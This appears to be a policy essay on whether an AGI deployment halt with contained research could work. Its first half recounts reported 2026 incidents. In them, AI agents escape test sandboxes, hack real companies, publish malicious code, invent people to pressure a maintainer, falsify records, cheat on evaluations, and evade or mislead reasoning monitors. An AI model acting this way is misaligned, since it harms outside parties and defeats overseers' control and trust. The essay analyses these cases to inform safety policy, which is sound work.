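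The agents took passwords and a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face and copied some private test data into a public dataset. They also got into accounts on four other public services, according to eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026). OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It concluded that training had reinforced similar cheating and that it should have applied more of its usual safeguards to the test. It also says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems. That may be true, but OpenAI knew by then what to look for, and the June alert had not been enough to stop a run.

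Claude Mythos Preview also broke out of a sandbox, in a test that Anthropic described in April, but in this case a researcher had told it to try. The model used what the company called a "moderately sophisticated" exploit, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026). The researcher learned of its success from an email the model sent. Without being asked, the model then posted about its exploit on several obscure but public websites, Futurism reported.

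Anthropic did not count this as a full escape. The model's weights were on a separate system with stronger security, and the model showed no ability to reach them or any of the company's internal services, according to a footnote quoted in *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*.

### Barriers that were missing

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents found in a review of 141,006 test runs. A fourth came to light in August. Irregular, a company that builds hacking tests, had supplied all the tests involved. The model was told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but it could reach the internet, and neither company had noticed.

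Four models got out this way:

- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January, after failing to abort its task.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. It did this in four separate runs, downloading users' data and deleting records. Its reasoning identified the company as real, but treated it as part of the exercise.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library that programmers use. The software was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
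- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.

Once Anthropic started looking, it found the first three incidents within a day, but the earliest of them dated from April. The January incident took longer to find because the first search had missed a set of records. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed the attacks either.

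In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were mainly an operational failure. The models had received false information about where they were, and they seemed to believe it. Anthropic (2026) withdrew that explanation after a series of experiments. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 partway through its attack, with the evidence edited to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop now looks partly like luck, since it continued in most reruns. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

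A closed connection would still have prevented all four incidents, but the experiments suggest that a facility can't rely on a model to stop when it finds an opening. Some monitors may not stop it either. One type, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed Mythos 5's attack because the reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic's newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught this behaviour.

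Other developers had the same problem. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that one of its models, in another of Irregular's tests, broke into a real website with the same name as a fictional target. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a Meta model also hacked a real company during a safety test, and describes a weakness in how the industry buys its tests. A source quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* blamed a failure to agree on procedures, which left each company with a different idea of how tests with internet access would run.

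AISI connected its tests to the internet so that agents could download tools as a human attacker would. It ran one hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

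The activity began on July 25, and an alert about unusual data transfers exposed it on July 28. AISI ended every run within an hour and found no resulting harm. AISI stresses that no agent broke out of the sandbox or attacked the institute's own systems. The instructions listed the networks that agents could attack but included no rules for using the internet. In some runs, errors made the task look impossible, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI concluded that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved.

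All these models had instructions to hack something, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. An Australian case casts some doubt on this. On June 18, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got into a government data portal, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026). It gained access to non-public files, in what may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, according to CNA's *Australia says OpenAI agent breached government health data portal* (2026). No medical records were accessed. Australian officials learned of the breach almost three months later, and OpenAI apologised for how it handled the incident, according to Smalley and Greig's *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026).

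### How often containment fails

Nobody knows how many incidents there have been, and outsiders discovered or announced several before the developer did. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, reported that independent researchers had traced the company's agents to further sites. Nolan (2026) also reported, in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, that OpenAI said nothing for weeks about agents that had turned a German wiki into a message board. The company had classed that episode as misalignment rather than a security breach, and said the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*.

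Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers are investigating tens of thousands of episodes, ranging from sandbox escapes to failed attempts to get around a safeguard. Some occurred in tests where the companies were trying to provoke misbehaviour, and most are not known to have harmed anyone. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, for example, tried to escape in 1.5% of runs of a test it could not complete any other way.

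Anthropic's July review is the most useful starting point for a rate, because it gives both the number of failures and the number of runs searched. The three incidents involved six runs:

141,006 ÷ 6 ≈ 23,500, or one run in 23,500

1,000,000 ÷ 23,500 ≈ 43 runs in every million

This figure is too unreliable to use as a forecast. Four of the six runs were repeats of one test and attacked the same company, so they are hardly independent. Counting incidents instead of runs gives three in 141,006, or about 21 per million. With only three events, chance alone gives a standard 95% interval of about 4 to 62 per million.

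The fourth incident came from records outside the original 141,006, so adding it to the six runs would not give a valid rate. Anthropic later searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious. Seven runs in 481 million is about one in 69 million, but much of the material searched had nothing to do with hacking, so the rate depends heavily on which runs one counts.

The figure also combines the chance that a connection is open with the chance that a model misuses it. The chance of an open connection depended largely on one supplier's mistakes, and another supplier might do much better or worse. The chance of misuse can be high. In AISI's tests, where the internet was always available, nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (about 21%) involved unauthorised actions. When Anthropic simulated the conditions of its own incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action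 about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Improving the models helps, but at those rates most of the protection has to come from keeping the connection closed.

Developers often point out that the models in these tests lacked the safeguards of released products. That is a good reason not to apply the figure to ordinary customers, but a weaker objection to applying it to a deployment halt, because researchers in a sealed facility would also need to switch off safeguards to find out what a system can do.

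Suppose a facility did have 43 incidents a year. If one in a thousand were catastrophic, the risk of catastrophe would be about 4% a year, which in the earlier example was enough to make waiting more dangerous than releasing the system. If only one in ten thousand were catastrophic, the risk would be about 0.4%, and waiting would be safer. Nobody has good evidence for either proportion. None of the known incidents came close to a catastrophe, but none involved a system that clearly met the stricter definitions of AGI.

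### Escapes from pathogen laboratories

Biologists have used containment for much longer, and they have not eliminated leaks. After the SARS epidemic of 2003 ended, the virus infected laboratory workers in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing. The Beijing infections, in the spring of 2004, spread beyond the laboratory and killed the mother of one of the workers. Investigators traced them to a batch of virus that staff wrongly believed they had inactivated. In August 2007, foot-and-mouth disease broke out among cattle near Pirbright, in southern England, where two laboratories worked on the virus. Investigators concluded that the virus had probably escaped through leaking drains.

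The Beijing accident closely resembles Anthropic's. In both cases, staff relied on a protection they had not checked well enough, and the danger had already spread by the time anyone found out. Pirbright is more like the Hugging Face case, where the way out was supporting equipment that connected the secure area to the outside. Both precedents suggest that a halt should come with funding for inspectors to test the barriers regularly, including the mundane parts of the building.

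Health officials ended the Beijing outbreak by isolating patients and their contacts, and British officials stopped foot-and-mouth by killing infected herds and restricting animal movements. An AI system that had copied itself to computers in several countries might be much harder to recover. A leak rate acceptable for a pathogen with a known treatment or a workable quarantine may therefore be too high for an AGI-level system.

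### What would have been different under a halt

The premise that containment holds well enough was false for the sandboxes that OpenAI and Anthropic's test supplier used in 2026, but it could still be true of a stricter facility. An air gap would have kept OpenAI's agents away from Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models away from their victims. It would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from taking over one of the company's research clusters or falsifying their records, because they did both inside its network. It also would not have made anyone act on the warnings in May and June. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers also doubt better security controls alone will prevent these kinds of incidents as agents become more capable.

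A theft of weights would be more serious than any of these incidents, because the developer could not switch the copy off. Anthropic says that no model copied itself out in the three incidents it disclosed in July. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face case reports no theft of weights, though the company restricted access to them afterwards. These accounts are only mildly reassuring, because copying a file leaves the original in place, so a developer might not know that its weights had been stolen.

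In early 2023, Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA language model with approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them online for anyone to download. The leak shows how quickly a restricted release can become public, but it is weak evidence of how well a sealed facility would protect weights, because Meta had already sent the files outside the company.

The premise that most catastrophic risk comes from wide release is harder to judge from these cases. A deployment halt would have allowed all of the hacking tests, and the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was never going to be released. A released model may even be safer in one respect than the same model in a laboratory. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise computer systems during ExploitGym tests can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with ChatGPT's instructions and software.

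Containment failures have done limited harm so far, and nobody was trying to cause it. After a wide release, some users would try to cause harm. Supporters of a halt can therefore still argue that release is the greater danger, but they can't treat the risk inside the laboratory as negligible. If a more capable system could do catastrophic harm after one escape, a ban on release might leave much of the danger in place.

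A halt could also make it harder for governments to learn about such failures. The European Union requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that the duty begins only when a company puts a model on the market. No new AGI-level system would reach the market under a halt, so the halt would need a reporting rule that applied from the first day of training.

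## Whether safety can be established inside containment

Even if nothing leaks, a halt achieves little unless the research makes the contained system safer, as the third premise requires. There is some good evidence that research can do this. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI compared it with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one test, the company took the hardest problems in ExploitGym, the hacking tasks behind the Hugging Face break-in, and planted an extra flag in a part of the test system that the model had no permission to attack. Sol mounted a substantial attack on that flag in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. In another test, Astra tried to get around barriers such as an "access denied" message in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol.

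OpenAI made these improvements before any customer had used the model, so a sealed facility could presumably make similar ones. But showing that the system is safe enough to release is much harder. OpenAI warns that a score of zero on the planted flag does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real use.

### How many clean tests it takes

Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of independent trials. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, which is close to e<sup>−np</sup>. That chance falls to 5% when np is about 3. After n clean trials, testers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than:

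upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ n

By the statistical rule of three, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 trials. If the system fails once in those 30,000 trials, the upper bound on its failure rate rises to about one in 6,300. The testers would then need about 47,000 trials in total, with no further failures, to bring the bound back to one in 10,000.

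The trials also have to resemble real use. Apollo Research gave Astra a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models. In 20,000 runs, the instructions explained how inaccurate data would cause harm, and Astra never falsified a data label. By the rule of three, its failure rate on that task is probably below one in 6,700. But in 10,000 runs without the explanation, it falsified labels 17 times, or about once in 590. An evaluator who extrapolated from only the first set of runs would have greatly underestimated the failure rate on an almost identical task.

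OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models, and had Astra redo the last step of each. OpenAI's monitor never flagged the most severe kind of misbehaviour, actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. If the monitor catches every case, the upper bound on the rate of such actions is about one in 18,000. If it misses half of them, the bound is about one in 9,000.

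Repeating a test scenario adds little evidence if the outcome depends mostly on the scenario. Running 300 scenarios 100 times each is then closer to 300 trials than to 30,000, and the bound on the failure rate is about 1%. The count also starts again whenever researchers change the system, because the clean trials were of the old version. A facility would therefore have to stop improving a system for long enough to test it. A thousand copies can finish 30,000 day-long trials in a month, but they would need 30 years if the failure appears only after a year of continuous work.

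Whether one failure in 10,000 is acceptable depends on how much harm a failure does. If customers give the system 100 million tasks a day, that rate means 10,000 failures a day. This could be acceptable if a failure meant a badly formatted spreadsheet. If one failure could cause a catastrophe, keeping the chance of it below 1% for a single day would require a failure rate below one in 10 billion. Establishing that rate would take about 30 billion trials without a failure.

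Even that calculation is too optimistic for an irreversible failure. Researchers cannot run 30,000 trials in which a system could seize control of the world's computers and count how often it does, because containment is meant to prevent that from happening even once. They have to count lesser offences, such as disabling its monitoring, and assume that a system prepared to do something much worse would commit those too. But a system planning one decisive act might avoid lesser offences because they would give it away.

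### Systems that recognise a test

The rule of three applies only if a system behaves the same way in a test as it does elsewhere. Apollo found that Astra often wrote in its reasoning that somebody might be testing it. At the second-highest setting for reasoning effort, this happened in 41.1% of Astra's samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, it happened in 50.6% of Astra's samples. Apollo had three days to test Astra and had access to its reasoning for two of them. It concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

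More realistic tests seem to help. When OpenAI replayed its employees' tasks, Astra mentioned the possibility of a test in its reasoning in only 9.6% of them, though this was still far above the 0.76% in the original work. After OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so its better behaviour was probably not due only to suspecting a test. This isn't conclusive, because a model can detect a test without writing anything about it.

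Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether Anthropic's newer models behave better because of improved training or because they detect the tests, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). If training is the reason, research is making the systems safer, but if the models are detecting the tests, the same fall in misbehaviour could mean that they are getting harder to measure.

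Cheating also distorts the results. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines it as breaking a task's rules or going outside its scope to reach the goal by a shortcut, such as attacking the software that runs the test. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* reported that Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs of the institute's hacking tests and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. Each model had 475 runs, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, so Sol tried to cheat in about 60 runs and Mythos Preview in about 37.

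AISI regards its figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some attempts. Models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, and often did not mention it in their reasoning. Staff therefore check the transcripts by hand before publishing a result. At Sol's rate, a test of 30,000 runs would include about 3,800 attempts to cheat, and a facility would need people to find and judge them. One mildly encouraging finding was that more capable models did not cheat more often. AISI thinks the details of training matter more, and a facility can change those.

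### Isolation against realism

Dan Lahav, chief executive of the testing company Irregular, argues that measuring what some models can do may require controlled access to the live internet, according to 华尔街见闻's *AI模型"越狱"事件频发，网络安全测试标准面临重构*, a Chinese news report. A human attacker can look up documentation, download tools and find a badly protected server, and a model without those options may appear less dangerous than it is. But models with live access attacked outsiders in both Irregular's faulty tests and AISI's deliberately open ones.

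A halt needs containment strict enough to rule out live access to the outside world, so the facility would have to simulate it. AISI tried this with Astra, using other AI models to simulate the internet. Astra attacked simulated software projects, and in some runs it invented identities to deceive their developers. It went out of bounds in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, but in only 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. However, Astra sometimes noticed mistakes in the simulation. AISI could not tell how much this had influenced its actions, and therefore could not tell how likely it was to attack real targets.

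A system that has only dealt with poorly simulated companies might also treat real companies as simulations after its release. Some of Anthropic's models have already treated real targets as part of an exercise.

Some simulations are already realistic. When OpenAI asked a model to pick the genuine record from pairs of real and replayed coding tasks, it picked the replay 42.6% of the time, where random guessing would give 50%. But OpenAI had the real tasks to copy. Nobody has records of how a whole economy responds to an AGI-level system, and a facility can't hire enough people to simulate one, so that evidence can come only from gradual release.

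One advantage of a sealed facility over today's laboratories is that evaluators would have more time, because under a halt there would be no launch date to meet. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that independent evaluators used to get about five weeks with a model before its launch and now sometimes get five days.

### Looking inside the system

Supporters of contained research can reply that counting failures is not the only way to establish safety. Engineers trust a bridge partly because they can calculate how it will carry a load it has never carried before. If researchers understood how an AI system reaches its decisions, they might be able to predict what it would do in situations too dangerous to test.

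The easiest place to look is the reasoning a model writes before it answers, often called its chain of thought. This has been useful but is becoming less reliable as models gain control over what they write there. OpenAI gave its models arbitrary rules about how to write their reasoning, such as alternating capital and small letters. In reasoning of roughly 1,000 tokens, Astra followed the rule 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. In one example, Astra was told to think about anything except the question. It described sunlight crossing a wooden desk and then gave the right answer.

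A model with that much control over its written reasoning could also keep incriminating thoughts out of it. When OpenAI instructed Astra to deliberately do badly on tests without giving itself away, Astra could evade even monitors designed to catch this. But OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning it needed for a hard task inside innocent text. Monitors also did much better when they could see Astra's actions as well as its reasoning. In a test of sabotage inside a copy of OpenAI's systems, Astra hardly ever got past the most sensitive monitor of this type, although it sometimes kept the company's ordinary monitoring from alerting the security team.

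Interpretability research studies the numbers that a network computes between receiving a question and producing an answer. Researchers can train a small detector to recognise the pattern in these numbers that accompanies a particular idea or behaviour, such as a false statement. They can also strengthen or weaken the pattern and see what changes. This lets them study test awareness directly, by weakening the pattern that appears when a model recognises a test and checking whether the model then behaves worse.

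These methods still explain only parts of what a frontier model does. A detector trained on known examples of deception may miss a new kind, and nobody can yet list everything that influences a model's decisions. OpenAI already uses such detectors as a first alarm, but it describes monitoring of internal activity as one of several possible replacements for reading the chain of thought, and admits real uncertainty about whether these will be enough. For now, interpretability can strengthen a case for safety but cannot make one alone. It is well suited to containment, though, because it needs the weights, chips and skilled people but no connection to the outside world.

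### A written case and its reviewers

Anthropic has made some progress towards the kind of safety case that could end a halt. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the company's models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of contributing to a catastrophe by acting on their own. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its argument about misalignment into eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities and that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Readers can see which claims the conclusion depends on and challenge each one separately. However, many of the claims rest on judgement, and the company lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

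Three METR researchers reviewed that argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They thought its report fell well short of ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They called their review relatively lightweight because it relied solely on the company's internal report.

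This is a serious problem for the third premise. An argument that a system is too weak to cause a catastrophe cannot end a halt on AGI-level systems, because they by definition match skilled people at most intellectual work. That argument is already becoming difficult to make. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it had to draw on past trends and information from Anthropic to reach that judgment.

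Outside reviewers can reject a weak case. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low, though the conclusion might still have been true. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that outsiders are ready to judge safety cases, because there is no settled way to measure whether a system would try to escape human control. Good scores on alignment tests may show only that the system learned to pass them during training.

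### What could end the halt

An exit condition can fail in two ways. If nobody can meet it, the halt becomes permanent, and if anybody can, the halt means nothing. The main candidates are all vulnerable to both:

| Exit condition | Who would judge | How the halt becomes permanent | How the condition becomes meaningless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | Proof-checking software, and people who decide what to prove | Nobody can define "safe" precisely enough | Developers prove something narrow and call the system safe |
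| Written safety case | A regulator or expert board | Reviewers can always ask for more evidence | The developer chooses the reviewers or controls what they see |
| Expert consensus | Whoever chooses and polls the experts | A few sceptics never agree | The organisers invite only optimists |
| Risk threshold | Whoever estimates the risk | Nobody can show that a very small risk is small enough | The developer moves the threshold or picks a favourable estimate |

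A proof would be the most reliable evidence if it covered the right property. Engineers might prove that security software never opens a forbidden connection. But the claim that an AI will not help to cause a catastrophe is about the whole world, and nobody knows how to write it as a mathematical property of a network's weights. If ending the halt required a proof of that claim, the halt could easily last forever.

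Consensus is also a long way off. MIRI expects today's methods to end in extinction, while Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considers most current models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones (*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, evhub, 2025). Even a single expert's estimate can vary widely. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as calling a 10% chance of extinction within 20 years a reasonable figure to give governments, and as saying on another occasion that he actually puts the existential threat above 50%. If a halt could end only when 95 of 100 chosen experts agreed, six sceptics could prolong it indefinitely. If a simple majority were enough, the result would depend mostly on who chose the experts.

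A numerical threshold is less objective than it looks, because someone has to estimate the number and then act on it. It can be unclear whether a system has crossed a threshold, as METR's doubts about Anthropic's July models illustrate. Anthropic also revised its threshold for automated research, and one for biological and chemical weapons, between its last two risk reports. The changes may have been sensible, but a developer bound by a halt should not be able to make them. After Astra reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, OpenAI strengthened the model's safeguards and then released it. A threshold therefore needs a rule for what happens when a system crosses it.

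The most workable condition is probably a written safety case, with numerical limits for the failures that testers can count and an independent body to judge the rest. The judges would need full access and the freedom to publish. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review, though Jurkovic and colleagues report that it removed nothing. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since given six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk assessors and has no veto over their risk analysis. That is a considerable improvement, but a company that grants access voluntarily can usually withdraw it. Secrecy is also a problem, because judges under a halt would often have to ask the public to trust conclusions drawn from evidence it could not see. Anthropic told METR that it redacted the November assessment to remove information that could speed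 up rival developers.

A system could also leave containment through a limited release. After 30,000 representative trials without a failure, the chance of any failure in a release limited to 1,000 similar tasks would be at most about 10%. That might justify a small release if failures were reversible, and the results would add to the evidence for a larger one. If a single failure could be catastrophic, 10% would be too high, and the people deciding on the release would have to rely on an understanding of the system that researchers do not yet have.

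## Whether any benefit can outweigh a risk of extinction

The fourth premise of the case for a halt is that the risk it removes outweighs the benefits it delays. Some supporters think they don't need to compare the two, because no benefit could outweigh a risk of human extinction. If they are right, the diseases an AGI-level system might cure can't justify releasing it early. But people mean at least three things by this claim, and some of these meanings support a deployment halt much less than they seem to.

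### Infinite, overwhelming or unfair

The boldest version treats extinction as infinitely bad. Economists and philosophers often compare risky choices by expected value: they multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add up the results. If extinction is infinitely bad, any chance of it at all swamps the sum:

p × (−∞) = −∞, for every p above zero

If extinction is treated as infinitely bad, a one-in-a-billion chance of it counts as much as a 50% chance. Every option carries some chance of extinction, if only because a secret project could break a ban, so all the options come out equally bad and the calculation can't be used to choose between them.

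A natural repair is to compare the probabilities of extinction first and consider benefits only to break ties. Bostrom has proposed a similar rule of thumb, Maxipok, which is to maximise the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) offers a counterexample. Suppose small terrorist groups could soon kill everyone with advanced biological weapons, and a strong world government would cut the chance of this from 1% to zero. The government would also be more authoritarian and make the future permanently 5% less valuable. If a good future is worth 100, refusing the world government has an expected value of 0.99 × 100 = 99, while accepting it has a value of 95. Someone following Maxipok would accept it anyway. A strict development halt raises the same problem because it would also need intrusive powers, such as tracking where AI researchers work. Someone who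 ranks extinction above everything else would accept almost any such power in return for a slightly lower risk.

Another version treats extinction as finitely bad, but so bad that any real chance of it outweighs everything else. About eight billion people are alive, so a 1% chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths. A large enough benefit could still outweigh that. The claim becomes much stronger if one also counts the people who would never be born. If there were 100 trillion of them (an invented figure), even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would mean losing 100 million expected lives.

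Counting future people can also support releasing an AGI-level system. Suppose the system adds one percentage point to the risk of extinction but removes two by helping people prevent an engineered pandemic. Anyone who cares mainly about future generations should then want it released. Counting future people gives a strong reason to think that higher incomes or better entertainment cannot outweigh a serious risk of extinction, but benefits that reduce that risk still could.

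The last version is that it may be unfair to impose a deadly risk on people who never agreed to it, even if the expected benefits are larger than the expected harm. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, critics object that cost-benefit analysis adds up gains and losses regardless of who gets them or who chose the risk. The philosopher Simon Caney, for example, argues that rich countries that continue to pollute gamble with poor people's basic rights while keeping nearly all the benefits. AI companies fit this description only partly, because their owners profit first but a new cure would also help many of the people who had borne the risk.

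Requiring every person's consent before a release is impractical, because nobody can ask eight billion people and a single refusal would block it. Patients who might have been cured have not consented to a halt either. Supporters of a halt can reply that a government's duty not to harm people is stronger than its duty to benefit them. The distinction is reasonable, but it is less convincing when the government forbids a company to offer a treatment than when it fails to invent one.

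Collective consent, such as the public support that the *Statement on Superintelligence* demands, is more workable. On this view, a benefit might outweigh the risk, but the public should decide whether it does. The public would also have to approve contained research, because a catastrophic leak would kill people who had never agreed to the research.

### What precautionary principles require

Precautionary principles are an attempt to turn "better safe than sorry" into a rule. There are many of them, but the philosopher Neil Manson found the same three parts in each, as Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, explain. A principle names a kind of harm, a level of knowledge about whether an activity would cause it, and a remedy. The strength of the principle depends on how its drafters fill in these parts. Two of the best-known versions, both written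 mainly with the environment in mind, fill them in quite differently:

| Part | Rio Declaration, 1992 | Wingspread statement, 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Serious or irreversible damage | Any threat of harm to human health or the environment |
| Knowledge | Less than full scientific certainty | Some causes and effects not fully established |
| Remedy | Uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures | Take precautions; whoever proposes the activity bears the burden of proof |

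Governments adopted the Rio wording at a United Nations conference, while about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote the Wingspread one. Rio demands very little, since, as Turner and Hartzell point out, people who take no precautions still comply with it as long as they don't give scientific uncertainty as their reason. An AI company could release a dangerous system because customers wanted it without breaking the rule. Rio also requires only cost-effective measures, so applying it would still involve weighing the benefits of deployment against the risk.

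Some lawyers nevertheless think the principle already binds governments. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) combine it with the right to life in international human rights law and conclude that states have a legal obligation to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. They acknowledge that lawyers still dispute the principle's exact meaning. Even if this obligation exists, a state might meet it with compulsory testing and licences, so the obligation alone does not show that states must halt deployment.

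Wingspread is much closer to a deployment halt, because the developer would have to show that a system was safe before releasing it. This need not mean proof beyond all doubt, since the usual demand, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is for evidence up to some threshold. The encyclopedia also notes that the burden of proof affects how much evidence people look for. A company that can sell its system until somebody proves it harmful may prefer not to know about the system's faults, whereas one that can't sell without evidence of safety has a good reason to produce some.

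The Wingspread version of the precautionary principle is too vague. It applies to any threat of harm, so it would cover even the chatbots of 2022. Turner and Hartzell object that it does not specify who must take the precautions or how much precaution is too much. They tried several more precise wordings and concluded that each made the principle clearer but less plausible.

The remedy divides supporters of a deployment halt from supporters of a full stop. Alan Randall, who has written a book on risk and precaution, argues that a good remedy should protect people from the threat and also produce evidence about it. Contained research could do both if the containment is good, while a full stop would protect people better but produce less evidence.

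### Choosing by the worst case

Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, is the usual way to make precaution precise. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates it with a choice between two gambles. In the first, you receive $100 or get shot, and in the second, you receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. Under maximin, you choose the second, and most people would do the same if they didn't know the odds. If they knew that the chance of being shot was one in ten million, some would sensibly take the first.

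Gardiner therefore limits the rule to cases that meet four conditions. Three come from the political philosopher John Rawls: nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes, the people choosing care little about gains beyond the minimum that maximin guarantees, and the options that maximin rejects could end in something unacceptable. Gardiner adds that the threats must be realistic. AGI meets some of these conditions better than others.

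Reliable probabilities are missing. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, asks whether the chance that AI will do horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and doubts that anyone has a basis for an answer. But people who can't agree on a number may still agree on a range. If they accept that the risk of extinction is between 1% and 50%, the expected deaths among people now alive are between 80 million and 4 billion. A measure that eliminated the whole risk and caused fewer than 80 million deaths would be worthwhile anywhere in that range. Sunstein calls this breakeven analysis. It makes maximin unnecessary unless the range starts close to zero, as many opponents of a halt think it does.

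The condition about gains is the hardest for AGI to meet. Gardiner thought climate change met it because the world economy could manage the cost of cutting emissions. Sunstein expects that eliminating the worst cases from AI would mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. How much those gains matter depends on who is choosing. A healthy person in a rich country might be content with today's medicine and AI, but for someone with an untreatable cancer, the guaranteed minimum is an early death.

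The economist Jonathan Aldred reads the condition differently. He argues that the gains can be large, as long as no amount of them could make up for the worst outcome. This reading lets maximin apply to AGI, but only by assuming that no benefit outweighs extinction, which is the claim maximin was supposed to support.

Extinction is an unacceptable outcome if anything is, and it is realistic enough to take seriously. In a 2022 survey that Druzin and colleagues cite, over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Since then, models have broken out of test environments and attacked real organisations. These facts don't establish how likely extinction is, but the condition requires only a credible threat.

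Sunstein himself sees some role for maximin, which he thinks makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, the possible gains are similar, and choosing caution doesn't sacrifice a great deal. He compares an option whose outcomes range from −5 to 10 with one whose outcomes range from −6 to 15. Maximin favors the first because its worst case is one point better, even though its best case is five points worse. That would be sensible if the one point were the difference between life and death, but silly if it were a small sum of money. He also imagines a society that faces up to 1,000 potentially catastrophic hazards of unknown probability. If it spent all it could on eliminating the first, it might have nothing left for a less severe but still terrible hazard that had a 90% chance of happening.

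Past uses of the rule are also a reason for some humility. Gardiner thought genetically modified crops were a good case for maximin, and the philosopher Jon Elster thought the same of nuclear power. Sunstein considers both examples badly out of date. Yet his own position is fairly close to that of people who support a halt. He thinks strong protective measures are reasonable, even if they later prove excessive, when the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and waiting for more information before acting would be imprudent.

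Cass Sunstein has also explored narrower principles than a general preference for safety. Under his catastrophic-harm principle, potentially horrific risks warrant special effort to prevent them. For irreversible harm, he and several other writers rely on option value, the extra value of a choice that people can still change after they learn more. Option value can justify delay even for someone with no special dislike of risk.

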